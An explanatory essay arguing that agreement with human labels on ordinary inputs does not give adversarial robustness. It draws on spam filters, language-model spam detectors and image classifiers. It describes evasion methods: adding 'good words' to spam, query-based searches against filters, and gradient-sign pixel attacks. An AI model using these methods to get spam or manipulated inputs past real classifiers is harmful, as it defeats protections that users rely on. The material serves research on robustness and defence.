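# Why matching human judgment on typical inputs fails to deliver adversarial robustness

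## The assumption and the terms needed to test it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. Developers usually make one by machine learning. They collect examples, ask people to label them, and adjust the program until its answers match the labels. Then they test it on further examples from the same source to measure its average-case accuracy. This is the share of inputs it classifies correctly when they are drawn at random from a fixed distribution (a source in which each kind of input appears with a fixed frequency). Adversarial robustness is how well the classifier performs when somebody is looking for inputs that it gets wrong.

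People seem to be both accurate on typical inputs and robust to adversarial ones, which makes it tempting to infer one property from the other. This inference rests on the general claim, here called the assumption, that a machine can learn to classify robustly whatever people classify reliably. Parts of the assumption are common in the research literature. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, treat human vision as evidence that robust classifiers exist, while noting that people's error rate is low but not zero. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, call it a "common assumption" of the field that perfectly robust and accurate classifiers exist for the standard datasets, with humans as the example. They question this, noting that machines outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly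 by exploiting brittle patterns that people ignore.

The assumption breaks into four premises:

1. A robust classifier exists, since people are one.
2. A machine can learn one with affordable data and computing.
3. Matching human labels on typical inputs finds it.
4. The human label stays clear and correct on inputs that an attacker chooses.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. The cases that follow, from spam filters to learned models of human approval, each test one or more of the premises. Premises 1 and 2 address most of the explanations that Bubeck and colleagues list for why known classifiers are vulnerable (no robust classifier exists, or finding one takes too much data or computation).

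Even premise 1 needs some care. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) gives limits on robustness that apply to every image classifier, including human vision. It illustrates them with a small change to the pixels that adds a visible parachute to a photograph. A person who then answers "parachute" has changed their answer after a small perturbation, but the new answer is correct. Whether this counts against human robustness depends on how an error is defined.

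### Average-case error and robust error

Let X be an input drawn at random from the distribution of ordinary inputs. Let f be the true labelling, so that f(X) is the category X really belongs to; for the tasks at issue here, that means the category careful people would assign. Let h be the trained classifier and h(X) its answer. The average-case error is

P[h(X) ≠ f(X)],

where P stands for probability over the random draw of X, and ≠ for "differs from". Average-case accuracy is one minus this number.

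Let B(X) be the set of all inputs into which the attacker may turn X, including X itself, since the attacker may leave it unchanged. The robust error is the probability that h errs on at least one input in B(X), and robust accuracy is one minus that. Robust error is never below average-case error because B(X) includes X. It can be far higher because a single error among billions of inputs in B(X) makes X count as a failure.

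The usual robustness score is still an average over starting points, because X is drawn at random and the attacker chooses only the change to it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) stress in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the score is therefore not a worst-case guarantee. An attacker who can also choose the starting point has more freedom than the formula allows for.

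### When the change alters the true label

The phrase "h errs" hides a choice. Write x′ for the changed input. One version of robust error holds the true label fixed:

P[some x′ in B(X) has h(x′) ≠ f(X)].

The other re-evaluates the true label after the change:

P[some x′ in B(X) has h(x′) ≠ f(x′)].

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the fixed-label version "constant in the ball" and the re-evaluated version "exact in the ball", where the ball is B(X). *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) calls them the "corrupted instance" and "error region" definitions, respectively. If no allowed change alters the true label, then f(x′) = f(X) throughout B(X) and the two versions give the same number.

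The two versions of robust error give different results when a change to the input alters the right answer. Gourdeau and colleagues use parity as an example. The inputs are strings of zeros and ones, and f says whether the number of ones is odd or even, so flipping any one digit changes the right answer. Suppose the classifier is perfect, h = f, and the attacker may flip one digit. Under the re-evaluated version, its robust error is 0, because it is right about every string. Under the fixed-label version, its robust error is 1, the worst possible, because its correct answer after each flip is judged against the old label. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers the extreme case, where the attacker may turn any input into any other. The best classifier by the fixed-label measure is then one that gives the same answer to everything, while the best by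 the re-evaluated measure is the true labelling itself.

The same thing happens with pictures. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that changing 20 pixels in an image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, can turn a 3 into what people read as a 5. They then took a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test digits, it would keep its correct answer if an attacker changed no pixel by more than 0.4 of the range from black to white. Within that limit, they altered digits by hand so that people would read a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on 12% of the altered images, about what guessing would give. The guarantee still held, but it only ensured that the classifier's answer would stay the same, and on these images the answer should have changed.

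Most experiments still hold the label fixed because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, the re-evaluated version is usually impossible to measure without labels for the changed inputs. An attack program may try thousands of changes to one image, and no experimenter can show them all to people. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) compromises by counting only changes that don't change the reference label. This matches the usual idea of an adversarial example, an input that someone alters or chooses to make a classifier err while people still label it correctly.

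These definitions don't specify how to treat an input that has no clear label. Tramèr and colleagues give their ideal labeller a "garbage class" for images that are not digits. Premise 4 matters here because if people hesitate or disagree about x′, then f(x′) is not well defined, and a classifier cannot meaningfully be right or wrong about it.

### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, what they know and how many attempts they get. For attacks that alter a given input, it determines B(X). Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker needs one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer, whether they have the model's internals or can only submit inputs and read the answers, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first. The order matters because a defender who has already seen an attack can train on its output, while it is much harder to build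 a defence that holds against attacks designed later with knowledge of it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), uses a similar scheme of goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Most research on images has used a narrow threat model, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change its pixels slightly. Two measures of the change's size are common. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

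CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, illustrates the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and each number has 256 possible levels. On a scale where each number runs from 0 to 1, the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, so an attacker may change every number at once by up to eight levels. The usual ℓ2 limit is 0.5 on the same scale, which an attacker can reach by changing a single number by half its range or all 3,072 by a little over two levels each.

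The gap between average-case and worst-case accuracy on this dataset is well documented. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ordinary classifier scores 99.5% on unaltered photographs. The most robust classifier in the comparison scores only 93.6% on unaltered photographs, and its accuracy falls to 75.28% under attack within the ℓ∞ limit. Its true robust accuracy may be lower, because a better attack could find errors that the standard set of attack programs used in the test missed.

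Researchers disagree about how much small-change robustness has to do with security. Both measures of size are poor guides to what people notice. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, yet by either measure it is usually a large change. Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product whose attackers would need their changes to be indistinguishable, and found no compelling case. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or add a thick border to get past an automatic copyright filter, because viewers will put up with it. But Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend the small-change problem as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness, and as something researchers could at least measure. They add that it remains largely unsolved.

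The boxing stream is an example of a more open-ended threat, in which the attacker can use any input that still serves their purpose. Here, the only limit is that the match must stay watchable. The attacker need not start from a random input X, and if they don't, robust error as a probability over X no longer describes the problem. The attacker succeeds if they can find any input that serves their purpose and that the classifier gets wrong.

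Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, designed a contest around a threat of this kind. Defenders submit a program that answers "bird", "bicycle" or nothing. Attackers receive the complete program and may submit any picture whatever, provided that a panel of people agrees unanimously that it plainly shows one or the other. One confident wrong answer breaks the defence, and a defence that lasts 90 days wins the main prize. The organisers chose the task because people can label arbitrary pictures of this sort robustly, and because machines can already reach perfect accuracy on a random test set. In other words, they picked a task where premises 1 and 4 look as safe as they ever will. (Other writers use "unrestricted" more narrowly. By the definition in *SCOOTER* (2025), the change may be of any size, but people must not notice that anyone has modified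 the image.)

The *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* set a warm-up against fixed attacks before its open contest, and allowed programs to abstain on a fifth of the warm-up images. An ordinary network scores 98.8% on clean pictures, 2.5% under an attack with an ℓ∞ limit and 8.0% under one that keeps the ℓ2 size small. An entry from December 2019 scores 100% on all the warm-up attacks, which is a real achievement, but its makers knew those attacks in advance. On their site, the organisers still list the open contest, where attackers can respond to the defence, as in preparation.

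### One error in a million

Suppose a classifier errs on one ordinary input in a million. A test set of 10,000 such inputs would show no errors about 99% of the time, and the developers would report perfect accuracy.

An attacker who knows nothing about the classifier can submit ordinary inputs at random. Each try fails with probability 0.999999, so n tries all fail with probability 0.999999 to the power n. That falls to 5% when n is about three million, which gives the attacker a 95% chance of having found an error by then. A person could not realistically make that many attempts by hand, but a script with unlimited free access might make them in an afternoon, so a threat model has to include the number of attempts.

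An attacker who can follow feedback needs far fewer queries. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features describe every input, that all 1,048,576 combinations are equally common, and that the classifier errs on exactly one of them. The error rate is again about one in a million. Suppose the classifier also reports a confidence score, which drops a little with each feature that matches the bad combination. The attacker starts with any input, flips one feature at a time and keeps every flip that lowers the score. This takes 21 queries, one for the starting input and one for each feature.

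Real classifiers rarely give such clean feedback, but similar searches still work on them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for images on which two classifiers confidently disagree, so that at least one must be wrong. The search used only the classifiers' reported probabilities, and each run tried at most 11,000 images, in 500 rounds of 22. This count isn't directly comparable to the three million above, because those classifiers misclassify a fifth or more of ordinary photographs. Gilmer and colleagues mention a closer comparison, a synthetic task on which an adversary could reliably find errors even when the model's test error was below one in a hundred million.

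Blind guessing can also find mistakes, if the guesses come from outside the test distribution. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier that was then the state of the art in robustness to small changes by drawing a line at a random angle across each digit. They used no knowledge of the model, and it took a median of six queries to find a mistake.

A test-set score measures performance on a distribution that the attacker does not sample from. Even an entirely accurate score can therefore be a very poor guide to how long an attacker will have to search for an error. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, points out in a dissenting note to their paper that security depends on whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and hardly ever on how much of the input space they fill. For most undefended image classifiers, one well-known method of altering an image causes an error with very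 high probability, even though the images it produces are such a tiny fraction of all possible images that random sampling would practically never produce one.

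## Spam filters and senders who rewrite their messages

Email spam filters were among the first machine-learned classifiers to face real adversaries. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) recount in *Adversarial Classification* that filters trained on labelled mail worked well at first, but spammers soon began inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. When developers changed the filters to catch these tricks, the spammers switched to new ones. The case mainly tests premise 3, that matching human labels on typical inputs finds a robust classifier. A person can still recognise an advertisement for pills with a few odd words at the bottom, so the correct label is rarely in doubt.

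### How a naive Bayes filter adds up words

The standard spam filter of the period was naive Bayes. To train one, a developer counts how often each word appears in messages that people labelled as spam and in messages that they labelled as legitimate. In the simplest version, each word then gets the weight

log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ],

where P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. Words that are more common in spam have positive weights, and words that are more common in legitimate mail have negative ones. The filter adds up the weights of all the words in a message, plus a starting value for how common spam is overall, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent pieces of evidence. The word "meeting" has the same weight in a note from a colleague as it does underneath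 an advertisement.

Suppose a message's score is the natural logarithm of the odds that it is spam, the threshold is 3, and a spam message scores 5. The sender adds four harmless words, each with a weight of −0.8, so each is about 2.2 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. The score falls to 5 − 4 × 0.8 = 1.8 and the message gets through, though any reader would still recognize it as spam. A score of 1.8 still puts the odds of spam at about six to one. The threshold of 3 corresponds to odds of about 20 to one, and developers set it that high because losing a legitimate message is usually much worse than letting in an advertisement. The sender therefore only has to bring the odds below 20 to one, not make the message look legitimate.

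On ordinary mail, a filter that identifies unsolicited advertisements and one that checks whether spam words outweigh the others nearly always give the same result, so labels on that mail can't be used to tell them apart. The words that senders add to evade the second filter resemble the non-robust features of image classifiers, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small change can reverse.

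### Filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues modelled filtering as a game between a filter and a sender. In their main experiment, the sender gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses one point for each word it adds, so adding more than 20 words is never worthwhile. The set B(X) of allowed changes is therefore every version of the message with up to 20 added words. The sender knows the filter's weights exactly and adds the fewest words that will get the message through.

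In tests on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones. Once the sender had added words, the filter missed all 481. Its accuracy over the whole collection would still be 83%, because most of the messages were legitimate and unaltered. When the sender could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408 spam messages.

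Dalvi and colleagues then built a second filter that takes the sender's strategy into account. Let A(x) be the sender's best disguise for a spam message x. For each incoming message x′, the second filter estimates

P(x′ arrives | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every x with A(x) = x′.

The filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the sender would have turned into x′. A message that falls just below the old threshold and contains exactly the words a sender would pick now counts as probable spam. The filter missed 93 of the disguised messages, one fewer than the ordinary filter had missed with no attack, and blocked no legitimate mail. Against the synonym attack, it missed 164.

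These strong results come from a game in which the developer can predict the sender's every move and the sender doesn't know that the filter has changed. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for more rounds, it never settled. Once a particular innocent word becomes common in spam, retraining makes it look less innocent, so the sender stops using it. After the next retraining, the word looks innocent again and the sender goes back to using it. The filter's performance went up and down between two levels, although it stayed well above that of plain naive Bayes.

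### Finding good words without knowing the filter

A year later, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, objected that real senders don't have complete knowledge of the filter. They tested senders who had to guess or experiment. They trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled and tested on 10,000 later messages to different users.

They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but chooses them all together to fit the labels as well as possible. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail. This rate is high partly because volunteers mislabelled some messages or disagreed about what spam is. At this setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, so it was better by the usual measure.

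Lowd and Meek then asked how many added words it would take to get half of the blocked spam through. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so much spam already contained random words. Common English words helped, but it took about 850 to 2,100 of them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), a sceptical review of word-adding attacks, cites these poor results. But Lowd and Meek also tried a slightly better guess, choosing words that were frequent in public collections of news or online discussion but rare in spam. With the best collection for each filter, they needed fewer than 150 words.

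A sender with an account behind the filter can do better by sending test messages to that account. The sender starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, then changes one into the other a word at a time until the verdict flips, which gives a message that the filter only just blocks. The sender then adds dictionary words to this message, one per test, and keeps each word that gets it delivered. A longer version also ranks the words by strength. Unlike the attacker in the earlier 20-feature example, the sender never sees a confidence score, only whether each message arrived.

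| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess from public word lists | 112 words, no tests | 149 words, no tests |
| First good words found by testing | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| Strongest good words found by testing | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but it was easier to beat for a sender who could run tests. It had a few very large negative weights, and its strongest good word supplied 63% of what a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained it to keep its weights smaller, attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. This is fairly direct evidence against premise 3, since the filter that agreed better with human labels was easier to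 beat.

*Adversarial Learning* (2005), by the same two researchers, helps explain why these searches succeeded. It proves that if a filter adds up weights for yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, a sender with one blocked message and one delivered message can find a disguise that needs at most twice as many changes as the best possible one. The number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of features, so the search stays manageable even when there are too many combinations to try them all. On the Hotmail filters, over half of the completed searches came within 17% of the best possible disguise, and the worst was 50% above it. Another 16% of searches against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy could not start, because swapping words in the body of the message never changed the verdict.

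Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, which was frequent retraining. In their experiment, senders could add up to 100 words from a list of 1,000. This reduced the spam that naive Bayes caught by 63% or 87%, depending on the list, and the spam that maximum entropy caught by more than 99%. After retraining on mail that included disguised spam, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. But the disguises in the final test used the same word lists as those in the new training data, and a real sender could look for new words. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that developers can retrain faster than spammers can search.

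### Language models as filters

Naive Bayes ignores word order and context, so it might have failed only because it is a crude method. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, are much better at using context. In *SpaLLM-Guard*, Salman, Basta and colleagues (2025) tested several of them on mobile text messages. They applied nine kinds of edit to 300 spam messages. Six were visible, such as inserting a space into a suspicious word, swapping two letters or substituting a similar word. The other three used invisible characters, lookalike letters from other alphabets, or control codes that change the order in which text appears on screen.

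GPT-4, with no special training for the task, caught 98.7% of the original messages and between 98.7% and 99.7% of the edited ones. DeepSeek caught 89.3% of the originals and between 81.6% and 94.9% of the edited ones, and did worst on invisible characters. Most of the visible edits made spam easier to catch, perhaps because odd spelling is itself a sign of spam. Salman and colleagues contrast these results with earlier tests in which older kinds of filter lost more than 40% of their accuracy to the same manipulations. Language models seem to have made these tricks much less useful.

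All 300 messages were spam, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. One version of Llama 2 caught at least 94.9% under every edit, but in a separate test on ordinary messages it also blocked 53% of the legitimate ones. GPT-4 blocked only 0.2% of legitimate messages in that test, so indiscriminate blocking doesn't explain its score. But it also missed 14.3% of the 5,000 spam messages there, compared with 1.3% of the 300, which were supposedly a random sample of the same 5,000. A difference that large would hardly ever occur by chance. The comparison between edited and original messages is probably more informative than the absolute figures.

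A second experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, trained filters based on GPT-2 and BERT, two small and much older language models. They looked for "magic words" that would get spam past a support vector machine, a simpler type of classifier, and added the same words to spam aimed at the language models. Without the words, the filters missed between 0% and 11% of spam, depending on the model, the amount of training and the email collection. The filters missed 100% when the words were at the start of the message, and between 27% and 53% when the words, or sentences made from them, came after the first sentence. Placing them at the end made little difference.

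Tang and Li attribute the effect of position to the way language models use earlier text as context. A simpler explanation is that their filters read only the first 32 tokens (words or parts of words) of each message. For one of the two collections, the attack added 23 words, which left room for at most nine tokens of the original spam. A person who saw only those 32 tokens might not have called the message spam either, so the 100% figure is weak evidence about how well a language model can classify a whole message. The results for words placed after the first sentence are more worrying, although the added text probably pushed some of the spam past the 32-token limit there too.

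Tang and Li also report that their filters are vulnerable to "data poisoning", which normally means that an attacker has tampered with the training data. In their experiment, they trained a filter on one collection and tested it on another, without any tampering, and performance dropped sharply. For example, a BERT filter trained on business email blocked about 80% of legitimate text messages. This shows that the filters depend heavily on the kind of mail they were trained on, which is a serious problem but distinct from data poisoning.

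Neither experiment included a search against the language model. Salman and colleagues chose their nine kinds of edit in advance, and describe no step in which they used a model's answers to decide on the next edit. None of the nine adds legitimate-looking text, the attack that had beaten naive Bayes. Tang and Li did search for effective words, but against a different classifier. GPT-4's good result therefore shows that it resists a fixed list of tricks, but not how many messages a sender would need to test before finding a wording that works, which is what Lowd and Meek measured for the older filters. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, would be a much harder test, as it is for the safeguards on AI systems.

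### Why spam filtering works anyway

Most people see very little spam. In *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022), Google says Gmail keeps more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware out of inboxes. That rate seems hard to explain if text filters are so easy to fool.

One reason is that the figure is an average over all the unwanted mail people send, including many crude messages, and not a success rate against the best-prepared sender. More importantly, Gmail relies on much more than wording. Kumaran lists characteristics of the sending machine's network (IP) address, the domain, whether bulk senders have authenticated themselves, and what users do with their mail. Rewriting a message doesn't change the first three.

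*The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen), an account of Google's system from around 2007, describes a running score for each source of mail, based on how much spam and legitimate mail it has sent. The system immediately labels messages from sources with very low scores as spam. By 2009, most large providers used some kind of reputation technology, according to *MAAWG explains messaging reputation assessment* (2009), an industry group's press release in Dark Reading.

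The current rules are stricter. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours, and the status is permanent. Bulk senders must authenticate their mail with both a public list of the servers allowed to send for their domain (SPF) and a cryptographic signature (DKIM). They should keep the rate at which users report their mail as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Since November 2025, Google has been enforcing the rules more strictly, including by rejecting mail that breaks them. Google's *Email sender guidelines* also warn that suddenly doubling the amount of mail can lead to sending limits or a loss of reputation.

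These rules also slow the search for good words. A sender staying below 5,000 messages a day from one domain would need nearly two weeks to run the 61,982 tests in Lowd and Meek's most thorough attack on naive Bayes, and the filter might change in the meantime. The quicker attack, with 3,083 tests, would still fit into a day. Google also tries to limit what each test reveals. Taylor and colleagues explain that sorting the spam folder by score would help users find legitimate messages that the filter blocked, but would give even more help to spammers who test their messages.

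Wording still affects whether Gmail blocks an email. Google's *Learn how Gmail blocks your messages* lists spam-like words as one reason, alongside the sender's history. Google doesn't say how much spam each signal stops, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much of the 99.9% depends on reputation.

Filters also have to keep adapting from a few examples, because the source and content of a spam campaign can change hourly, Taylor and colleagues report. Salman and colleagues trained several older kinds of classifier on text messages released in 2012 and, without updating them, tested them on spam from 2020 to 2023. The share of spam caught by one of these, a support vector machine, fell from 98% to 7%. Mixtral, a language model trained on the same old messages, caught 81% of the new spam, and 93% when its instructions included five recent examples.

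Retraining works by adding past attacks to the typical mail the filter learns from, but it needs people to label the new messages, and many users rarely report anything. Taylor and colleagues point out that if fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies could enter the training data as legitimate mail. Premise 4 is also less secure here than it first appeared, because Google counts anything the user doesn't want as spam, and some people want the same bulk mail that others report.

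The success of spam filtering is therefore poor evidence that a machine can learn to classify robustly whatever people classify reliably. People can recognise most spam from the text alone, but mail providers get their results by adding evidence that readers seldom look at and by correcting the filter after some spam has got through.

Spammers can obtain even a good reputation. Taylor and colleagues found spammers creating thousands of accounts at free email services, whose outgoing mail is authenticated and comes from a respected domain. Opening an account required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to keep automated programs out. The spammers passed the puzzles to people. Some of these people may have been paid, and others solved the puzzles to get into a website, without knowing what the solutions were for.

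## Image classifiers fooled by changes people do not notice

Image classifiers can be fooled by changes that a person would miss, unlike the extra words a spam sender adds, which any reader can see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found this in deep neural networks, which classify an image by passing its pixel values through many layers of adjustable weights. They took photographs that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and used a search program to look for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give that label. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals, but the network called a series of them "ostrich", even though they showed quite different things.

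The network's labels match people's labels on ordinary photographs but differ from them on altered versions that people can't tell apart from the originals. Nobody doubts the right label for these pictures, so premise 4 is not the problem.

### How the gradient gives the change

Szegedy and colleagues used a slow search. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single step is often enough. Their method reuses a calculation from training. To train a network, a program computes its loss on each image, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The program then computes the gradient, which says how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and moves the weights in the opposite direction. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the pixels:

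1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Work backwards through the layers to get the gradient with respect to the pixels. This gives one number for each pixel value, which is positive if raising that value would raise the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of each number.
4. Add a small amount ε to every pixel value with a positive sign, and subtract ε from every one with a negative sign.

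As a formula, this is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)),

where x is the image, y the correct label, J the loss and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. No pixel value moves by more than ε, so the change stays within an ℓ∞ limit of ε. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and pull the image back inside the limit whenever it strays outside. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

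With ε at a quarter of the range from black to white, one network misclassified 89.4% of altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can see a change that large but still read the digits easily. Much smaller changes are enough to fool a network on photographs. In the best-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues, ε corresponds to the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can store.

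Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Consider a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, much as a naive Bayes filter adds up the weights of words. If every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that its weight favours, the score changes by

ε × m × n,

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. Suppose a small photograph has 3,072 values, every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each value then contributes only 0.001, but together they move the score by 3.07. If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds, the odds change by a factor of about 22. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score by only about 0.06. In a photograph with 50 times as many values and weights of the same size, the aligned change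 would be 50 times larger, without any single pixel changing more than before.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a classifier of this kind, which told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. The gradient step, with ε at 0.25, raised the error rate to 99%. This result suggests that deep networks may be vulnerable because they behave too much like simple weighted sums over small distances. Researchers had suspected that the networks were vulnerable because they differ so much from weighted sums.

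### Why the same change fools different networks

Szegedy and colleagues also found that a change made for one network often fooled others, including those with a different design or trained on entirely different images. This is called transfer, and it means attackers can work out a change on a network they own and use it against one whose weights they can't see.

Transfer also counts against simple overfitting as the cause. A network overfits when it learns accidents of its training images that don't hold for new ones. Two networks with no training images in common should learn different accidents, so a change that exploits one network's accidents should rarely work on the other. But transfer rates can be high. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) altered CIFAR-10 photographs, within the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, so that one network would give a chosen wrong label.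 A freshly trained network of the same design gave the same wrong label 52.1% of the time.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks have learned the same non-robust features. To define these precisely, take a task with two categories, so that the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function g that turns an image into a number, shifted so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

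E[y · g(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over ordinary images. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · g(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful but non-robust feature is, on average, positively correlated with the correct label on ordinary images and negatively correlated with it under attack. Ordinary training selects features only for how well they predict the label, so it does not favour a robust feature, such as a visible ear, over an equally predictive pattern that people can't see.

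### Training on patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building new training sets. The first kind, the "robust dataset", is meant to contain only features that a robust network uses. They started with a network made robust by adversarial training, in which each step trains the network on images altered to make it err. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps, until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the original. They gave the adjusted image the original's label. Any feature that the robust network ignores should now come from the random image, and so should not help predict the label.

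They then trained a new network on these images without any attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure starting from an ordinary network instead of a robust one. The table gives accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test photographs, both unaltered and attacked under two limits on the ℓ2 size of the change.

| Training images and method | Unaltered | ℓ2 limit 0.25 | ℓ2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
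| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust dataset, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Control dataset, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset produced a moderately robust network, though it was much less robust than the adversarially trained one. The fragile networks were trained by the same ordinary method, so the difference in robustness must come from the images.

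In the other, more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong label for each training photograph and altered the photograph slightly, within an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, until an ordinary network gave it that label. They then recorded the wrong label as the correct one, so to a person the collection looks like normal photographs with the wrong names on them. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

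When Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random, the new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. In a harder version, they always used the next category on the list, so every photograph of a cat, for example, had the same wrong label. A network that learned from what people can see in these pictures would mislabel nearly every test photograph, yet the new network scored 43.7%. When they shifted the test labels along the list in the same way, it matched only 16.2% of them. The outcome reversed when they used a robust network to make the alterations, with the new network matching 5.8% of the true labels and 65.5% of the shifted ones.

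The same experiments on larger photographs, taken from ImageNet and sorted into nine broad categories, gave 87.9% accuracy with random labels and 64.4% with shifted ones. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in that set, so a classifier that always answered "dog" could score about 58%, which makes these figures harder to interpret.

The only useful information in the mislabelled CIFAR-10 photographs was in changes that people barely notice, yet networks trained on them classified new, unaltered photographs much better than chance. The patterns that an attack manipulates are therefore, at least in part, real regularities in the data. This also explains transfer, in which adversarial examples made for one network fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs of network on the shifted-label photographs, which they had altered to fool a sixth network. The designs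 that learned most from these photographs were also fooled most often by the sixth network's adversarial examples.

### Objections and replies

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these results, and *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects their comments. Two sceptics, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the experiments that used mislabelled photographs. The remaining disagreement was about what the experiments mean.

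Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations also carry faint traces of features that people do use. He trained a simple classifier that could only use ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% on real photographs after training on the randomly labelled ones, so part of the 63.3% probably comes from these traces. It scored 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the photographs with shifted labels. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the success with shifted labels.

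Eric Wallace showed that networks can also learn from other kinds of wrong label, such as another model's mistakes on its training data, so the new network may have been merely copying the old one. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that it copies the old network's features, but argue that this wouldn't help on real photographs unless those features were predictive.

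Nakkiran's objection is the most substantial. He built adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no others. At each step, his method changes the image to push the target network towards the wrong label while keeping ten other networks' confidence in the right label high. The changes fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a new network only 0.8% of the time. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with these examples, the network trained on them scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had learned nothing useful from the changes. Some adversarial examples are therefore "bugs", peculiarities of one network that don't reflect any regularity in the data.

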